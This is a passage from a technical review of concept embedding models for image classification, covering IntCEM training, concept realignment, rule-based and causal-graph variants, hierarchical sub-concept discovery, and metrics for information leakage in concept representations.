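Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested IntCEM on the full and reduced versions of CUB, on CelebA and on two tasks with handwritten digits. In the digit tasks, the model sees 12 digits and predicts whether their sum is at least 30, half the maximum. Four of the digits can't exceed 2 and four can't exceed 4, so some digits can affect the sum much more than others. The full digit task labels all 12 digits as concepts, and the reduced one labels eight.

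Each cell below gives the score with no corrections, with half of the concepts corrected in random order, and with all of them corrected. Scores are accuracies for the photographs and AUCs for the digits. The last column gives the best score among four scalar models at each of these three levels of correction.

| Task | IntCEM | CEM | Best scalar CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 92.1 / 95.7 / 99.5 | 90.1 / 93.4 / 96.7 | 87.7 / 90.9 / 94.8 |
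| Digits, reduced | 89.4 / 92.1 / 95.0 | 86.6 / 89.1 / 91.5 | 86.5 / 88.6 / 91.5 |
| CUB | 78.0 / 96.1 / 99.9 | 79.0 / 89.7 / 96.8 | 78.2 / 92.3 / 99.0 |
| CUB, reduced | 74.7 / 85.9 / 96.5 | 75.5 / 82.3 / 91.5 | 68.4 / 66.1 / 76.7 |
| CelebA | 38.1 / 52.0 / 70.0 | 31.0 / 38.8 / 48.1 | 24.5 / 29.1 / 31.0 |

On both versions of CUB, IntCEM is about a point less accurate than the CEM before any corrections and much more accurate after all of them. With the complete concept list, the CEM falls behind the best scalar model as corrections accumulate, but IntCEM does not. Once every concept has been corrected, IntCEM misclassifies about one bird in 1,000, compared with about one in 30 for the CEM.

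The most striking result is on CelebA, where only the two unlabelled attributes remain to be determined once all six concepts are known. If each model's errors on these two were independent and equally common, IntCEM's 70% accuracy would mean it got each one right about 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the CEM. IntCEM's training therefore also made the embeddings more informative about the unlabelled attributes.

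Embeddings seem necessary for this kind of training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added the new losses to scalar CBMs on the reduced CUB task. Models with probabilities in the bottleneck did not improve, while models with logits there improved only after many corrections, and their results varied widely between runs. As with RandInt, correcting a scalar concept blocks the gradient to the encoder, whereas in an IntCEM the gradient still reaches the selected embedding.

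### The learned policy against simpler ones

The next table shows IntCEM's scores after about a quarter of the concepts had been corrected under different policies.

| Task | Random | Uncertainty | CooP | Learned policy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.8 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 99.9 |
| Digits, reduced | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 91.7 | 98.5 |
| CUB | 88.5 | 93.4 | 94.7 | 94.1 | 99.8 |
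| CUB, reduced | 78.3 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 90.2 |
| CelebA | 42.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 62.5 |

The learned policy clearly beat random order, but it beat CooP only on the digits. A fixed order based on average gains in the validation data did about as well on the digits, with scores of 95.1 and 91.5. This makes sense because the digits with the widest range matter most in every example. On the photographs, uncertainty alone performed almost the same as CooP. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not test the expected-change policy, so its value for an IntCEM is unknown.

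The oracle's large lead overstates how much a better policy could achieve. On the full digit task, a CEM scored 99.1 with a quarter of its concepts corrected in the oracle's order, but 96.7 with all of them corrected. Correcting the rest lowered the score because the oracle uses the right answer to choose which concepts to correct and which to leave out, and no policy without the answer could do this reliably.

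A good policy for choosing which concepts to correct and the new training each help a CEM, and using both helps more than either alone. With a quarter of the concepts corrected on CUB, a CEM scored 84.1% in random order and 89.1% with CooP. IntCEM, which uses the new training, scored 88.5% in random order and 94.7% with CooP.

It is less clear which part of the training matters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a version of IntCEM on random corrections instead of ones selected by a policy. When they corrected concepts in random order, this version scored within about half a point of the full IntCEM on four of the five tasks. The gap was large only on CelebA, where it scored 53.4% after all corrections, against 70.0% for the full IntCEM. The extra weight on the final answer doesn't seem essential either, since values of γ from 0.5 to 2 gave similar results on CUB, and a value below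 1 gives the final answer *less* weight than the first. Most of the benefit on CUB may come from training on longer sequences of corrections than RandInt provides, with whole groups of concepts corrected together.

### What the training costs

On CUB, an IntCEM took 65 seconds per training epoch, compared with 41 for a CEM. It also needed more epochs on average, although the number varied widely between runs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the learned policy can make up for the extra training time because it takes 2.9 milliseconds per query, compared with 4.8 for CooP. But training an IntCEM takes about two hours longer on average, and it would take roughly four million queries to save that much time. The uncertainty policy is as fast as the learned one and needs no training.

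The more serious drawback is that IntCEM predicts concepts less accurately than the CEM. In the 2023 tests, its concept ROC-AUC on CUB was 92.5%, two points below the CEM's, and it fell further as the weight on the rollout loss increased. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that a model trained to rely on corrections can tolerate more mistakes before it receives them.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found a larger gap in their 2025 comparison. IntCEM's concept ROC-AUC was 84.3% on CUB, compared with 89.6% for the CEM, and 84.3% on AwA2, compared with 94.8%. The difference was at most about a point and a half on the reduced versions of both tasks, and IntCEM was slightly ahead on CelebA. For CUB and AwA2, they set γ to 1.5, which gives the final answer 92% of the weight when T = 6. That may have contributed to the weaker concept predictions, but they used the same value on the reduced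 AwA2 task, where the gap was small. Poor concept predictions are a problem for anyone who reads them as an explanation or uses them to decide what to correct.

IntCEM is also more vulnerable than a CEM to human error. All the corrections it receives in training are true, so it doesn't learn to discount false ones. Its accuracy dropped sharply when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately supplied a handful of wrong values. The drop was even larger under the learned policy, which selects the concepts with the most influence on the label.

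Sampling sequences of corrections may not be necessary. MixCEM, a later design, is instead trained with an added loss for predicting the label from the true concept values alone. In the 2025 tests on ordinary images, it responded to corrections about as well as IntCEM or better.

### Updating the other concepts

Like a CEM, an IntCEM does not update its other concepts after a correction, so a birder who confirms a yellow breast may next have to answer a question about a yellow belly. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network to a finished model to update them, leaving the model itself unchanged.

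After each correction, this realignment network receives the full list of concept values, with the person's answers in place of the model's estimates. It outputs new estimates for the remaining concepts and keeps the person's answers fixed. The label predictor and the policy that selects the next concept then use the updated list. For example, if the belly is now almost certainly yellow, an uncertainty policy selects a different concept. To train the network, Singhi and colleagues simulated sequences of corrections and minimised the average cross-entropy between the updated estimates and the true concepts. This needs no labels beyond those used to train the original model.

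The savings were largest for scalar models trained sequentially:

| Target | Corrections without realignment | Corrections with realignment |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 93.9% label accuracy | about 24 | about 16 |
| AwA2, 98% label accuracy | 19 | 12 |
| CUB, concept loss cut tenfold | 23 | 11 |
| AwA2, concept loss cut tenfold | more than 60 | about 16 |

Realignment mainly improved CEMs' concept predictions. On CUB, it nearly halved the concept loss averaged over the intervention curve, but raised average label accuracy only from about 90.0% to 91.4%. On AwA2, average label accuracy was already above 99% and barely changed. Realignment also helped IntCEMs, whether Singhi and colleagues trained the extra network afterwards or together with the model. On CUB, an IntCEM with realignment reached a concept loss of 0.1 after 11 corrections instead of 20, though label accuracy again improved less.

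These savings depend on how closely the concepts are related. In CUB and AwA2, images of the same species share concept labels, so a few answers reveal most of the others. On CelebA, which lacks such shared labels, realignment reduced a CEM's average concept loss by only about 9%. Singhi and colleagues attribute the small gain to CelebA's fewer and noisier concepts.

The order of corrections during training also affects how much a realignment network helps. When corrections came in random order, a network trained on corrections in order of uncertainty still helped, but less than one trained on corrections in random order. All the simulated answers were correct, so the tests did not measure how far a mistaken answer would spread to related concepts.

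## Rules, causal graphs and sub-concepts built from embeddings

A CEM shows its user a probability for each concept, but its label predictor computes the label from vector entries that have no names. Barbiero and colleagues, several of whom had helped design the CEM, raised this objection in 2023. If the vector for "yellow" begins 2.3, 0.3, −3.5, nobody can say what the 2.3 stands for. A simpler label predictor doesn't help, because a decision tree trained on the vectors would produce rules such as "if the third number for 'yellow' is below −1, answer 'banana'".

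### A logical rule for each input

The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) uses concept vectors only to build a logical rule for each input, and then evaluates that rule on the concept probabilities.

Each class has two small networks, which process one concept vector at a time. The first outputs the concept's role, near 1 if the rule should include the concept unchanged and near 0 if the rule should negate it. The second outputs the concept's relevance, near 0 if the rule should ignore it. The rule joins the relevant concepts with "and". For a banana, the rule might be "yellow and not round", which ignores softness.

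The calculation uses fuzzy logic, in which truth values lie between 0 and 1, "and" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts from 1. For a concept with probability p, role r and relevance s,

match = min(max(1 − r, p), max(1 − p, r))

term = max(1 − s, match)

The match is high when the probability agrees with the role. An irrelevant concept gets a term near 1 whatever its match, and the class score is the smallest term. Here is an invented example for "banana":

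| Concept | Probability | Role | Relevance | Match | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Round | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The score is 0.7, and a user can see that doubt about the colour limits it. If the user sets "yellow" to 1 and the rule stays the same, that term rises to 0.9 and the score to 0.8. But the rule may change, because correcting a concept in a CEM also replaces its vector, and DCR computes the concept's role and relevance from that vector.

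Barbiero and colleagues trained DCR on vectors and probabilities from a CEM. On Dot and CelebA, its ROC-AUC for the label was up to about 25% higher than that of decision trees and other readable models that used only the probabilities. On XOR, DCR recovered all four correct rules. When adding two handwritten digits without any concept labels, it reached 97.4% accuracy, against 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems given the rules of addition in advance. One of its rules gave the sum 17 when the first digit was a 9 and the second an 8, or the reverse.

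The rule shows how the concept values produced the answer, but neural networks chose the rule using the same vectors of unnamed numbers. On Dot, this choice must account for most of DCR's lead, because the concepts alone allow at most 75% accuracy. To exceed that, a model has to give different answers to some inputs with the same concept values, and DCR can do this only by changing the rule. For example, if two inputs both have neither concept present, the rule for label 1 might be "not the first and not the second" for one input, which is true, and "the first and not the second" for the other, which is false. Each rule correctly describes the last step of the calculation but doesn't explain why the networks chose it.

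A test on CelebA suggests the same. The models learned from one set of face attributes and then received a partly different set, in which moustaches replaced beards, for example. Interpretable models that used only probabilities did little better than chance, while DCR still worked well because the vectors carried information about both sets.

The rules can also mislead someone looking for the cause of a mistake. Barbiero and colleagues list four wrong predictions on the Trigonometry task and attribute them to wrongly predicted concepts. However, the first two signs differ in all four, and this is the only case in which the signs do not determine the label, so the model may have predicted the concepts correctly but used a wrong rule.

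Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that DCR's overall behaviour may not be directly interpretable, and they approximate it by joining all the rules for a class with "or". They also note that rules can become long. By default, the relevance network tends to keep about half of the concepts, which would mean rules of about 56 terms on CUB, although users can adjust this. *CLMN* (2025), which uses similar role and relevance networks for text, predicts that a classifier based on the rules alone would perform badly because it would not make full use of the feature vectors. DCR's results show that such a classifier need not perform badly when the rule can change with every input, but this flexibility also makes the choice of rule hard to explain.

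### Concepts in a causal graph

DCR still treats the concepts as separate inputs to the label. In *Causal Concept Embedding Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) instead arranged concepts and labels in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, so that correcting one concept can change others. They renamed the design in *Causal Concept Graph Models* (2025).

Every concept or label is a node in the graph, and the model computes an active and an inactive embedding for it from the photograph. If no arrow leads to a node, the model estimates its probability from its own embeddings, as a CEM does. For any other node i, it uses the nodes with arrows leading to i, called its parents:

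pᵢ = fᵢ({aᵢⱼ · (pⱼ c⁺ⱼ + (1 − pⱼ) c⁻ⱼ)})

The expression in round brackets is parent j's mixed embedding, aᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow, and fᵢ is a small neural network. The model works through the graph from causes to effects.

Suppose an arrow of strength 1 runs from "yellow breast" to "yellow belly". "Yellow breast" has a probability of 0.2, an active embedding of (2, 0) and an inactive one of (0, 1), so its mixed embedding is (0.4, 0.8). If the network for "yellow belly" subtracts twice the second number from the first, the logit is −1.2 and the probability of a yellow belly is 0.23. When a birder confirms the yellow breast, the mixed embedding becomes (2, 0) and the probability of a yellow belly rises to 0.88. Correcting "yellow belly" would not change the prediction for "yellow breast", because no arrow runs in that direction.

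The model can learn the graph during training. Each arrow's initial strength depends on how much uncertainty remains about one variable when the other is known. Training then adjusts the strengths, removes weak arrows and penalises loops. During training, each fᵢ also receives the true values of the parents instead of the model's estimates, which prepares the network for corrections and reduces leakage. Alternatively, a separate causal discovery algorithm can derive the graph from the labels.

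Averaged over all concepts and labels, the graph model's accuracy was within about a point of a CEM's on three datasets (78.2% against 79.2% on CelebA, for example) and higher on the fourth, CIFAR-10 (93.3% against 92.0%). Its main advantage came with corrections. After seven corrections on CelebA, its accuracy on the *uncorrected* variables had risen by about 15 percentage points, while that of scalar CBMs and CEMs had barely changed.

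Dominici and colleagues also tested whether a user could cut the connection between two variables. They fixed the values of the nodes between them, changed the first variable and measured how much of its original effect on the second remained. None of the effect remained in the graph model, while in a CEM it grew to 106% of its original size on the CelebA dataset. The graph model's result follows from its design, since a change can travel only along the graph's arrows.

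Such a test matters for fairness because a user might want to stop a predicted gender from influencing a later decision. But it doesn't show that the later decision uses no information about gender, because the photograph still determines every embedding, and the vector for "smiling" could encode gender even when no arrow connects the two nodes. Each step in the graph is also as hard to interpret as a CEM's label predictor unless a logical rule replaces the network fᵢ, an option Dominici and colleagues describe.

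The arrows describe how the model reaches its predictions, not how the world works. Dominici and colleagues point out that a model could predict heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer, although smoking causes lung cancer. The distinction matters for their own face examples, where a graph learned from CelebA has an arrow from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick". Under that graph, adding lipstick could not change whether a face is "attractive", yet in a published what-if example it changes a face from "not attractive" to "attractive". The examples presumably come from different trained models.

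De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed structuring the bottleneck according to a model of real-world causes. They argue that ignoring those causes makes concept-based models less reliable on unfamiliar data and makes fairness constraints harder to impose.

### Finding sub-concepts in a trained CEM

These graphs connect only concepts that already have labels. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) searched a trained CEM's vectors for finer, unlabelled concepts, such as "contains onions" within "contains vegetables". They then built these concepts into a hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM).

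The search, called Concept Splitting, starts by running the CEM on its training images and storing each concept's mixed vector. It splits each concept's vectors into two sets, according to whether the CEM predicted the concept to be present or absent. On each set it then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each vector by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary. Here the dictionary had 12,288 features, with an average of 32 active for each 16-number vector.

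Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, which counts as present in an image when the feature is active. A person can name the sub-concept by looking at the images that activate the feature most strongly. Sub-concepts from the first set of features are positive and can be present only when the parent concept is present, while those from the second set are negative and can be present only when it is absent.

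A HiCEM then trains on the original labels and the new ones. It first computes a preliminary active vector for "contains vegetables". A separate layer for each positive sub-concept turns this vector into one for that sub-concept, and a shared scoring function converts the result into a probability. The parent's active embedding is the sum of the sub-concept vectors, each multiplied by its probability. A second module does the same for the negative sub-concepts and the inactive embedding.

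The parent's own probability depends on the most likely sub-concept of each kind:

p = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻),

where p⁺ is the highest probability among the positive sub-concepts and p⁻ the highest among the negative ones. Suppose onions have a probability of 0.7 and the vector (2, 1), carrots have 0.2 and (0, 3), and p⁻ is 0.4.

| Correction | Active embedding of "vegetables" | Probability of "vegetables" |
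|---|---|---|
| None | (1.4, 1.3) | 0.65 |
| Onions absent | (0, 0.6) | 0.40 |
| Carrots present | (0, 3) | 1 |

Marking carrots as present sets their probability to 1, every other positive sub-concept to 0 and the parent to 1. The carrot vector then becomes the parent's whole embedding. This works well for sub-concepts that exclude one another, such as the exact value of a digit. But a kitchen can contain both carrots and onions, and confirming the carrots then removes the onions from the bottleneck.

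### Checks against human labels

To test the discovered sub-concepts, Hill and colleagues trained CEMs on coarse concepts and held back the human labels for finer ones. They paired each held-back concept with the discovered sub-concept that matched it best, if the match had a ROC-AUC above 70%. They then measured how well the HiCEM predicted the human labels on new images. As a control, they trained a HiCEM without sub-concept labels and matched its sub-concepts in a similar way. The kitchen scenes are computer-generated, and the task is to identify one of ten recipes from the ingredients.

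| Task | Coarse concept | Held-back concept | Sub-concept ROC-AUC, HiCEM | Sub-concept ROC-AUC, control | Label accuracy, HiCEM | Label accuracy, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | first digit above 3 | first digit is 6 | 93% | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| Shapes | polygon | square | 93% | 88% | 87% | 89% |
| CUB | light wings | white wings | 85% | 81% | 74% | 76% |
| AwA2 | patterned | stripes | 88% | 73% | 98% | 98% |
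| Kitchens | contains fruit | contains apples | 88% | 75% | 65% | 66% |

Splitting improved the scores by 4 to 15 points over the control and lowered label accuracy by at most two points. The control also scored high, so a high score can come from matching alone, without any discovered labels. An ordinary CEM trained on the same discovered labels predicted the sub-concepts as well as the HiCEM did, so the hierarchy did not improve these predictions.

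The averages include only the discovered sub-concepts that had a match, and the HiCEMs were trained only on those. The results therefore don't show what share of the discovered features a person would find meaningful. They also understate the human effort required, because the held-back labels were used to select and name the useful features.

ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, had no such labels, so Hill et al. asked 20 people, mostly students, colleagues, friends and family, to judge the sub-concepts. Software had named each selected sub-concept with one of 20,000 common English words. In 67.9% of answers, participants said the name was an example of the parent concept or meant the same thing, compared with 4.0% for random words. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases and disagreed in 38.7%. For random images, they agreed in 0.9% of cases.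 Some of the disagreement may come from poor names rather than poor sub-concepts, but a user would face both problems.

Correcting the original coarse concepts improved HiCEMs as much as it improved CEMs. Correcting discovered sub-concepts usually raised accuracy too, although some corrections had no effect or lowered it very slightly. On CUB and the kitchens, HiCEMs gained more from these corrections than a CEM with the same discovered labels did, which is the clearest evidence that the hierarchy is useful.

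### Deeper hierarchies

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, March 2026) extended the search to a further level, so that "fruit" could contain "apple" and "apple" could contain "red apple". Its new autoencoder has 4,096 main features, each with its own dictionary of 512 finer ones. A finer feature can contribute only when its main feature is active.

The new model, Deep-HiCEM, gives every sub-concept its own active and inactive embeddings. One layer compresses the mixed vectors of all the sub-concepts into the parent's embedding, so carrots and onions can both contribute fully. The parent's probability comes directly from its two preliminary vectors, as in a CEM, and no longer depends on the most likely sub-concept.

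On a new set of kitchen images with several varieties of apple, potato and pepper, the average ROC-AUC was 80% for sub-concepts and 79% for the level below them. Most of the held-back varieties had a match in every training run. Label accuracy was within one percentage point of a HiCEM's on all five tasks.

Corrections were less dependable, and some lowered accuracy, particularly on the new kitchens. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels caused this. If a feature called "red apple" also responds to red peppers, a correct answer about apples can give the label predictor the wrong information.

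### Information in the original vectors

The digit task gives the clearest evidence that a CEM's vectors contain finer concepts than their labels. The model receives two digits from 0 to 6 and predicts their sum, but its only concepts are whether each digit is above 3. If all seven digits are equally common, someone who knows only these two concept values can guess the sum correctly for at most 13 of the 49 pairs, or 27%. A scalar CBM scored 23%. The CEM scored 92%, so its vectors must carry much more information about the digits than the two concepts do. Concept Splitting recovered many of the exact digit values.

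When Hill and colleagues replaced the CEM's vectors with artificial ones that encoded each digit exactly, the ROC-AUC rose from 93% to 100%. This suggests that the main limit was how clearly the CEM's vectors encoded the digits, not the search method.

Vectors can encode finer concepts even when they don't improve accuracy. In the kitchen experiment, the scalar CBM and the CEM both identified 66% of the recipes, but the CEM's vectors contained recognisable information about individual ingredients.

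None of these tests shows that a vector contains only finer versions of its own concept. Hill and colleagues compared features from the "fruit" vector with types of fruit but did not check whether the same vector also encoded pasta or vegetables. The species clusters in the 2022 "white wings" vectors suggest that vectors often contain such unrelated information.

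## Measuring what the embeddings carry besides their concepts

The species clusters and the discovered sub-concepts show that a CEM's vectors contain information beyond their concepts, but not how much. Researchers have proposed several scores to measure it. Most were designed for scalar models and proved difficult to adapt to vectors.

### Impurity scores

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) proposes two scores based on how well a concept's representation predicts other concepts. Some of this predictive power is legitimate, because concepts are often correlated in the data. The oracle impurity score (OIS) therefore uses the true concept values as a baseline.

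For each pair of concepts i and j, a small network learns to predict the true value of j from the learned representation of i. The resulting ROC-AUCs form a table, π(ĉ, c). A second table, π(c, c), contains the same scores with the true value of i as the input. With k concepts, the score is

OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

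Suppose "white wings" and "webbed feet" are independent, so the true value of one predicts the other only at chance, a ROC-AUC of 0.5. Suppose also that each learned representation predicts its own concept perfectly, but the representation of the wings predicts the feet with a ROC-AUC of 0.8, and the representation of the feet predicts the wings with 0.6. These last two scores exceed chance by 0.3 and 0.1, so the OIS is √(0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.32.

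The niche impurity score (NIS) is designed to detect information spread over several representations. It is computed by removing every representation whose correlation with a given concept exceeds a threshold, then testing how well a network can predict that concept from the rest. The score is the ROC-AUC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and thresholds. A score of 0.5 means the remaining representations contain no information about the concept.

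Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on artificial representations of five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure version, each concept's value was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 slices and chose the slice according to which of the other four concepts were present. The OIS rose from 4.7% for the pure version to 22.6% for the impure one, and the NIS rose from 66.3% to 72.4%. Several established scores from a related field barely changed.

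The scores also helped explain why some corrections fail. Two scalar models, one with probabilities in its bottleneck and one with logits, had similar accuracy on computer-drawn shapes. Correcting randomly chosen concepts raised the probability model's accuracy but sharply lowered the logit model's. The logit model had considerably higher impurity on both scores.

However, the pure version should have scored zero on the OIS. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found the same problem in trained models. They computed the OIS for scalar models with independent training and 0-or-1 concept values, which together prevent leakage. The scores were clearly above zero and comparable to those of models that leaked substantially.

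This is partly because the formula counts missing information as well as extra information. If a model predicts five independent, evenly split concepts with 90% accuracy and leaks nothing, each concept's own ROC-AUC is 0.9 instead of 1, which alone gives an OIS of about 0.09.

The OIS also varies between repeated measurements of the same model, because each measurement requires training new networks, more than 12,000 for the 112 CUB concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that the resulting uncertainty usually hid the differences between models. The NIS did worse, since it was high even for models without leakage and tended to fall as leakage increased. Neither score directly measures information about the label, which joint training rewards.

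### Excess information about the label and other concepts

Parisini and colleagues proposed two scores that compare the information in a predicted concept with the information in its true value. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) measures extra information about the label y:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Here I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and H is uncertainty, as before. Dividing by H(y) expresses the excess as a share of the total uncertainty about the label. When the model predicts a concept badly, its learned representation contains less information about the label than the concept's true value does, and the formula counts the excess as zero.

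Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures extra information that two predicted concepts share:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and pairs of concepts.

Take a simple world where white wings and webbed feet are independent, each occurs in half of all birds, and a bird is a gull exactly when it has both. A scalar model gives these values:

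| White wings | Webbed feet | Gull | Predicted "white wings" | Predicted "webbed feet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| no | yes | no | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| yes | no | no | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every prediction is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A quarter of the birds are gulls, so H(y) is 0.811 bits. The true value of "white wings" provides 0.311 bits about the label, because half of the white-winged birds are gulls. The predicted value provides all 0.811 bits, because only gulls get 0.9. The CTL for this concept is (0.811 − 0.311) / 0.811 = 0.62. For "webbed feet" it is 0, and the model's average is 0.31.

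The true concepts share no information, but the predicted ones share 0.5 bits, because a wing value of 0.8 or 0.9 reveals whether the feet are webbed. The two predictions have entropies of 1.5 bits and 1 bit, so the ICL is 0.5 / √1.5 = 0.41.

Such leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. If the label predictor predicts "gull" whenever the wing value exceeds 0.85, it classifies every bird correctly. But when a user confirms that a bird without webbed feet has white wings, the value rises from 0.8 to 1 and the prediction wrongly changes to "gull".

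*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead measures I(y; ĉ | c), the information about the label that all the predicted concepts together provide beyond what all the true concepts provide. This is zero in the gull example because the two true concepts already determine the label. The measure captures information that the whole concept set lacks, such as the two missing attributes in the CelebA task. CTL also captures information that has moved from one concept into another, which matters when someone corrects concepts one at a time.

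### How well the scores predict failed corrections

To validate their scores, Parisini and colleagues trained scalar models with different weights on the concept loss, some with probabilities in the bottleneck and others with logits. For each model, they measured label accuracy after correcting every concept and subtracted it from the accuracy of a label predictor trained directly on the true concepts. The difference is the accuracy a fully corrected model loses because of leakage.

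Ordinary accuracy can fail to show this loss at all. Two of their models, trained on images of three-dimensional shapes, predicted all concepts and labels correctly. After full correction, one lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points.

The table gives the correlation between each leakage score and this loss. For the three synthetic datasets, it shows the versions whose concepts are independent or weakly correlated.

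| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated numbers | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Flat shapes | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL had a higher correlation than the OIS on all five, and on three further versions with strongly correlated concepts. Its advantage was large on real photographs but small on the shapes. ICL did slightly worse than the OIS in three of the eight comparisons. Even CTL accounts for only about half of the variation between models on CUB, where its correlation was 0.72, and about a quarter on skin lesions, where it was 0.49.

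The scores also helped identify what causes leakage in scalar models. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts, and in 7 of 9 when a linear label predictor had to learn a nonlinear task. A larger weight on the concept loss generally reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Logits leaked more than probabilities, which suggests that a representation with more capacity than its concept needs will store other information. A CEM's vectors have far more capacity than logits or probabilities.

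Other researchers have adopted both sets of scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the impurity scores, while *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses CTL and ICL. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the latter two to four kinds of model, with one training run for each:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
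| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

*Measuring What Matters* attributes the near-zero scores of the energy-based model (ECBM) to the model predicting the label from the image rather than from the concepts. The concepts then don't have to carry extra information, so a low score doesn't show that a model bases its answer on its concepts. The CEM's score is also hard to interpret. If it measures the concept probabilities, it leaves out the vectors that the label predictor uses, and if it measures the vectors, comparing it with scores for single-number concepts is unreliable.

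### Measures for vectors

That comparison is unreliable because mutual information is estimated from a limited number of examples, and the error depends on how many numbers the representation contains. If we subtracted the estimate for a yes-or-no concept from the estimate for a 16-number vector, the difference would include this error as well as the leakage. In their case study of CEMs, Parisini and colleagues therefore dropped the subtraction and compared CEMs with one another.

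They computed three averages from the mixed vectors ĉᵢ:

| Measure | Formula, before averaging | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Label information | I(ĉᵢ; y) / H(y) | how much a concept's vector reveals about the label |
| Own-concept information | I(ĉᵢ; cᵢ) / H(cᵢ) | how much it reveals about its own concept |
| Other-concept information | I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) / H(cⱼ) | how much it reveals about a different concept |

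Across CEMs, the amount of label information in the embeddings closely followed label accuracy, while concept accuracy followed neither. Parisini and colleagues concluded that CEMs rely heavily on concepts-task leakage for their accuracy. This fits the earlier finding that a CEM recognises birds almost as well when trained with a small fraction of the concept labels. When Parisini and colleagues projected the vectors for one concept onto two dimensions, the points clustered by label, and more finely by the values of the other concepts.

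They then varied the RandInt rate and the weight on the concept loss. Raising both made the vectors more informative about their own concepts, as intended, but also more informative about the other concepts by a similar amount. They found no setting that improved concept learning while reducing interconcept leakage. In scalar models, by contrast, more weight on the concept loss usually reduces both kinds of leakage.

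The concept probabilities of the same CEMs behaved like those of a scalar model, with CTL and ICL falling as the concept loss was weighted more heavily. The extra information seems to move from probabilities that users can see into vectors they can't interpret. Checking only the probabilities would therefore suggest that stronger training on the concepts had solved the problem.

Dropping the baseline weakens the evidence for interconcept leakage. If grey wings and grey tails usually occur together, a vector that better represents grey wings will also carry more information about the tail, even without leakage. When concepts are independent, any information a vector carries about another concept goes beyond what its own concept implies. The measures are therefore better for tracking how leakage changes with training than for estimating how much of it a CEM has.

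### Alignment leakage

Parisini and colleagues also describe alignment leakage, which can arise when a model receives corrections during training. They call an embedding "aligned" when it matches the concept's true state, meaning the active embedding c⁺ when the concept is present and the inactive embedding c⁻ when it is absent. A correct intervention selects the aligned embedding. Alignment leakage occurs when aligned embeddings contain more information about the label than unaligned ones.

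If J is the label information defined above, the alignment score is

[J(c⁺ aligned) − J(c⁺ unaligned)] + [J(c⁻ aligned) − J(c⁻ unaligned)].

The score lies between −2 and 2, and zero means no alignment leakage. It needs both brackets because a concept may be present in only a few species. The label is less uncertain on photographs of those species, so even vectors that identified every bird perfectly would make the first bracket negative. The second bracket would then be positive by the same amount.

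RandInt encourages this difference because whenever it replaces a concept's probability, the task loss directly trains only the aligned vector.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that four species are equally common and one concept, "standing on a branch", is unrelated to species. In every photograph, the aligned vector identifies the species and the unaligned vector contains only noise. The alignment score is (1 − 0) + (1 − 0) = 2. If the model is wrong about the branch, the mixture is mostly noise and the species prediction is poor. When a person corrects the concept, the informative vector replaces the noise and the prediction becomes right, even though standing on a branch is unrelated to species.

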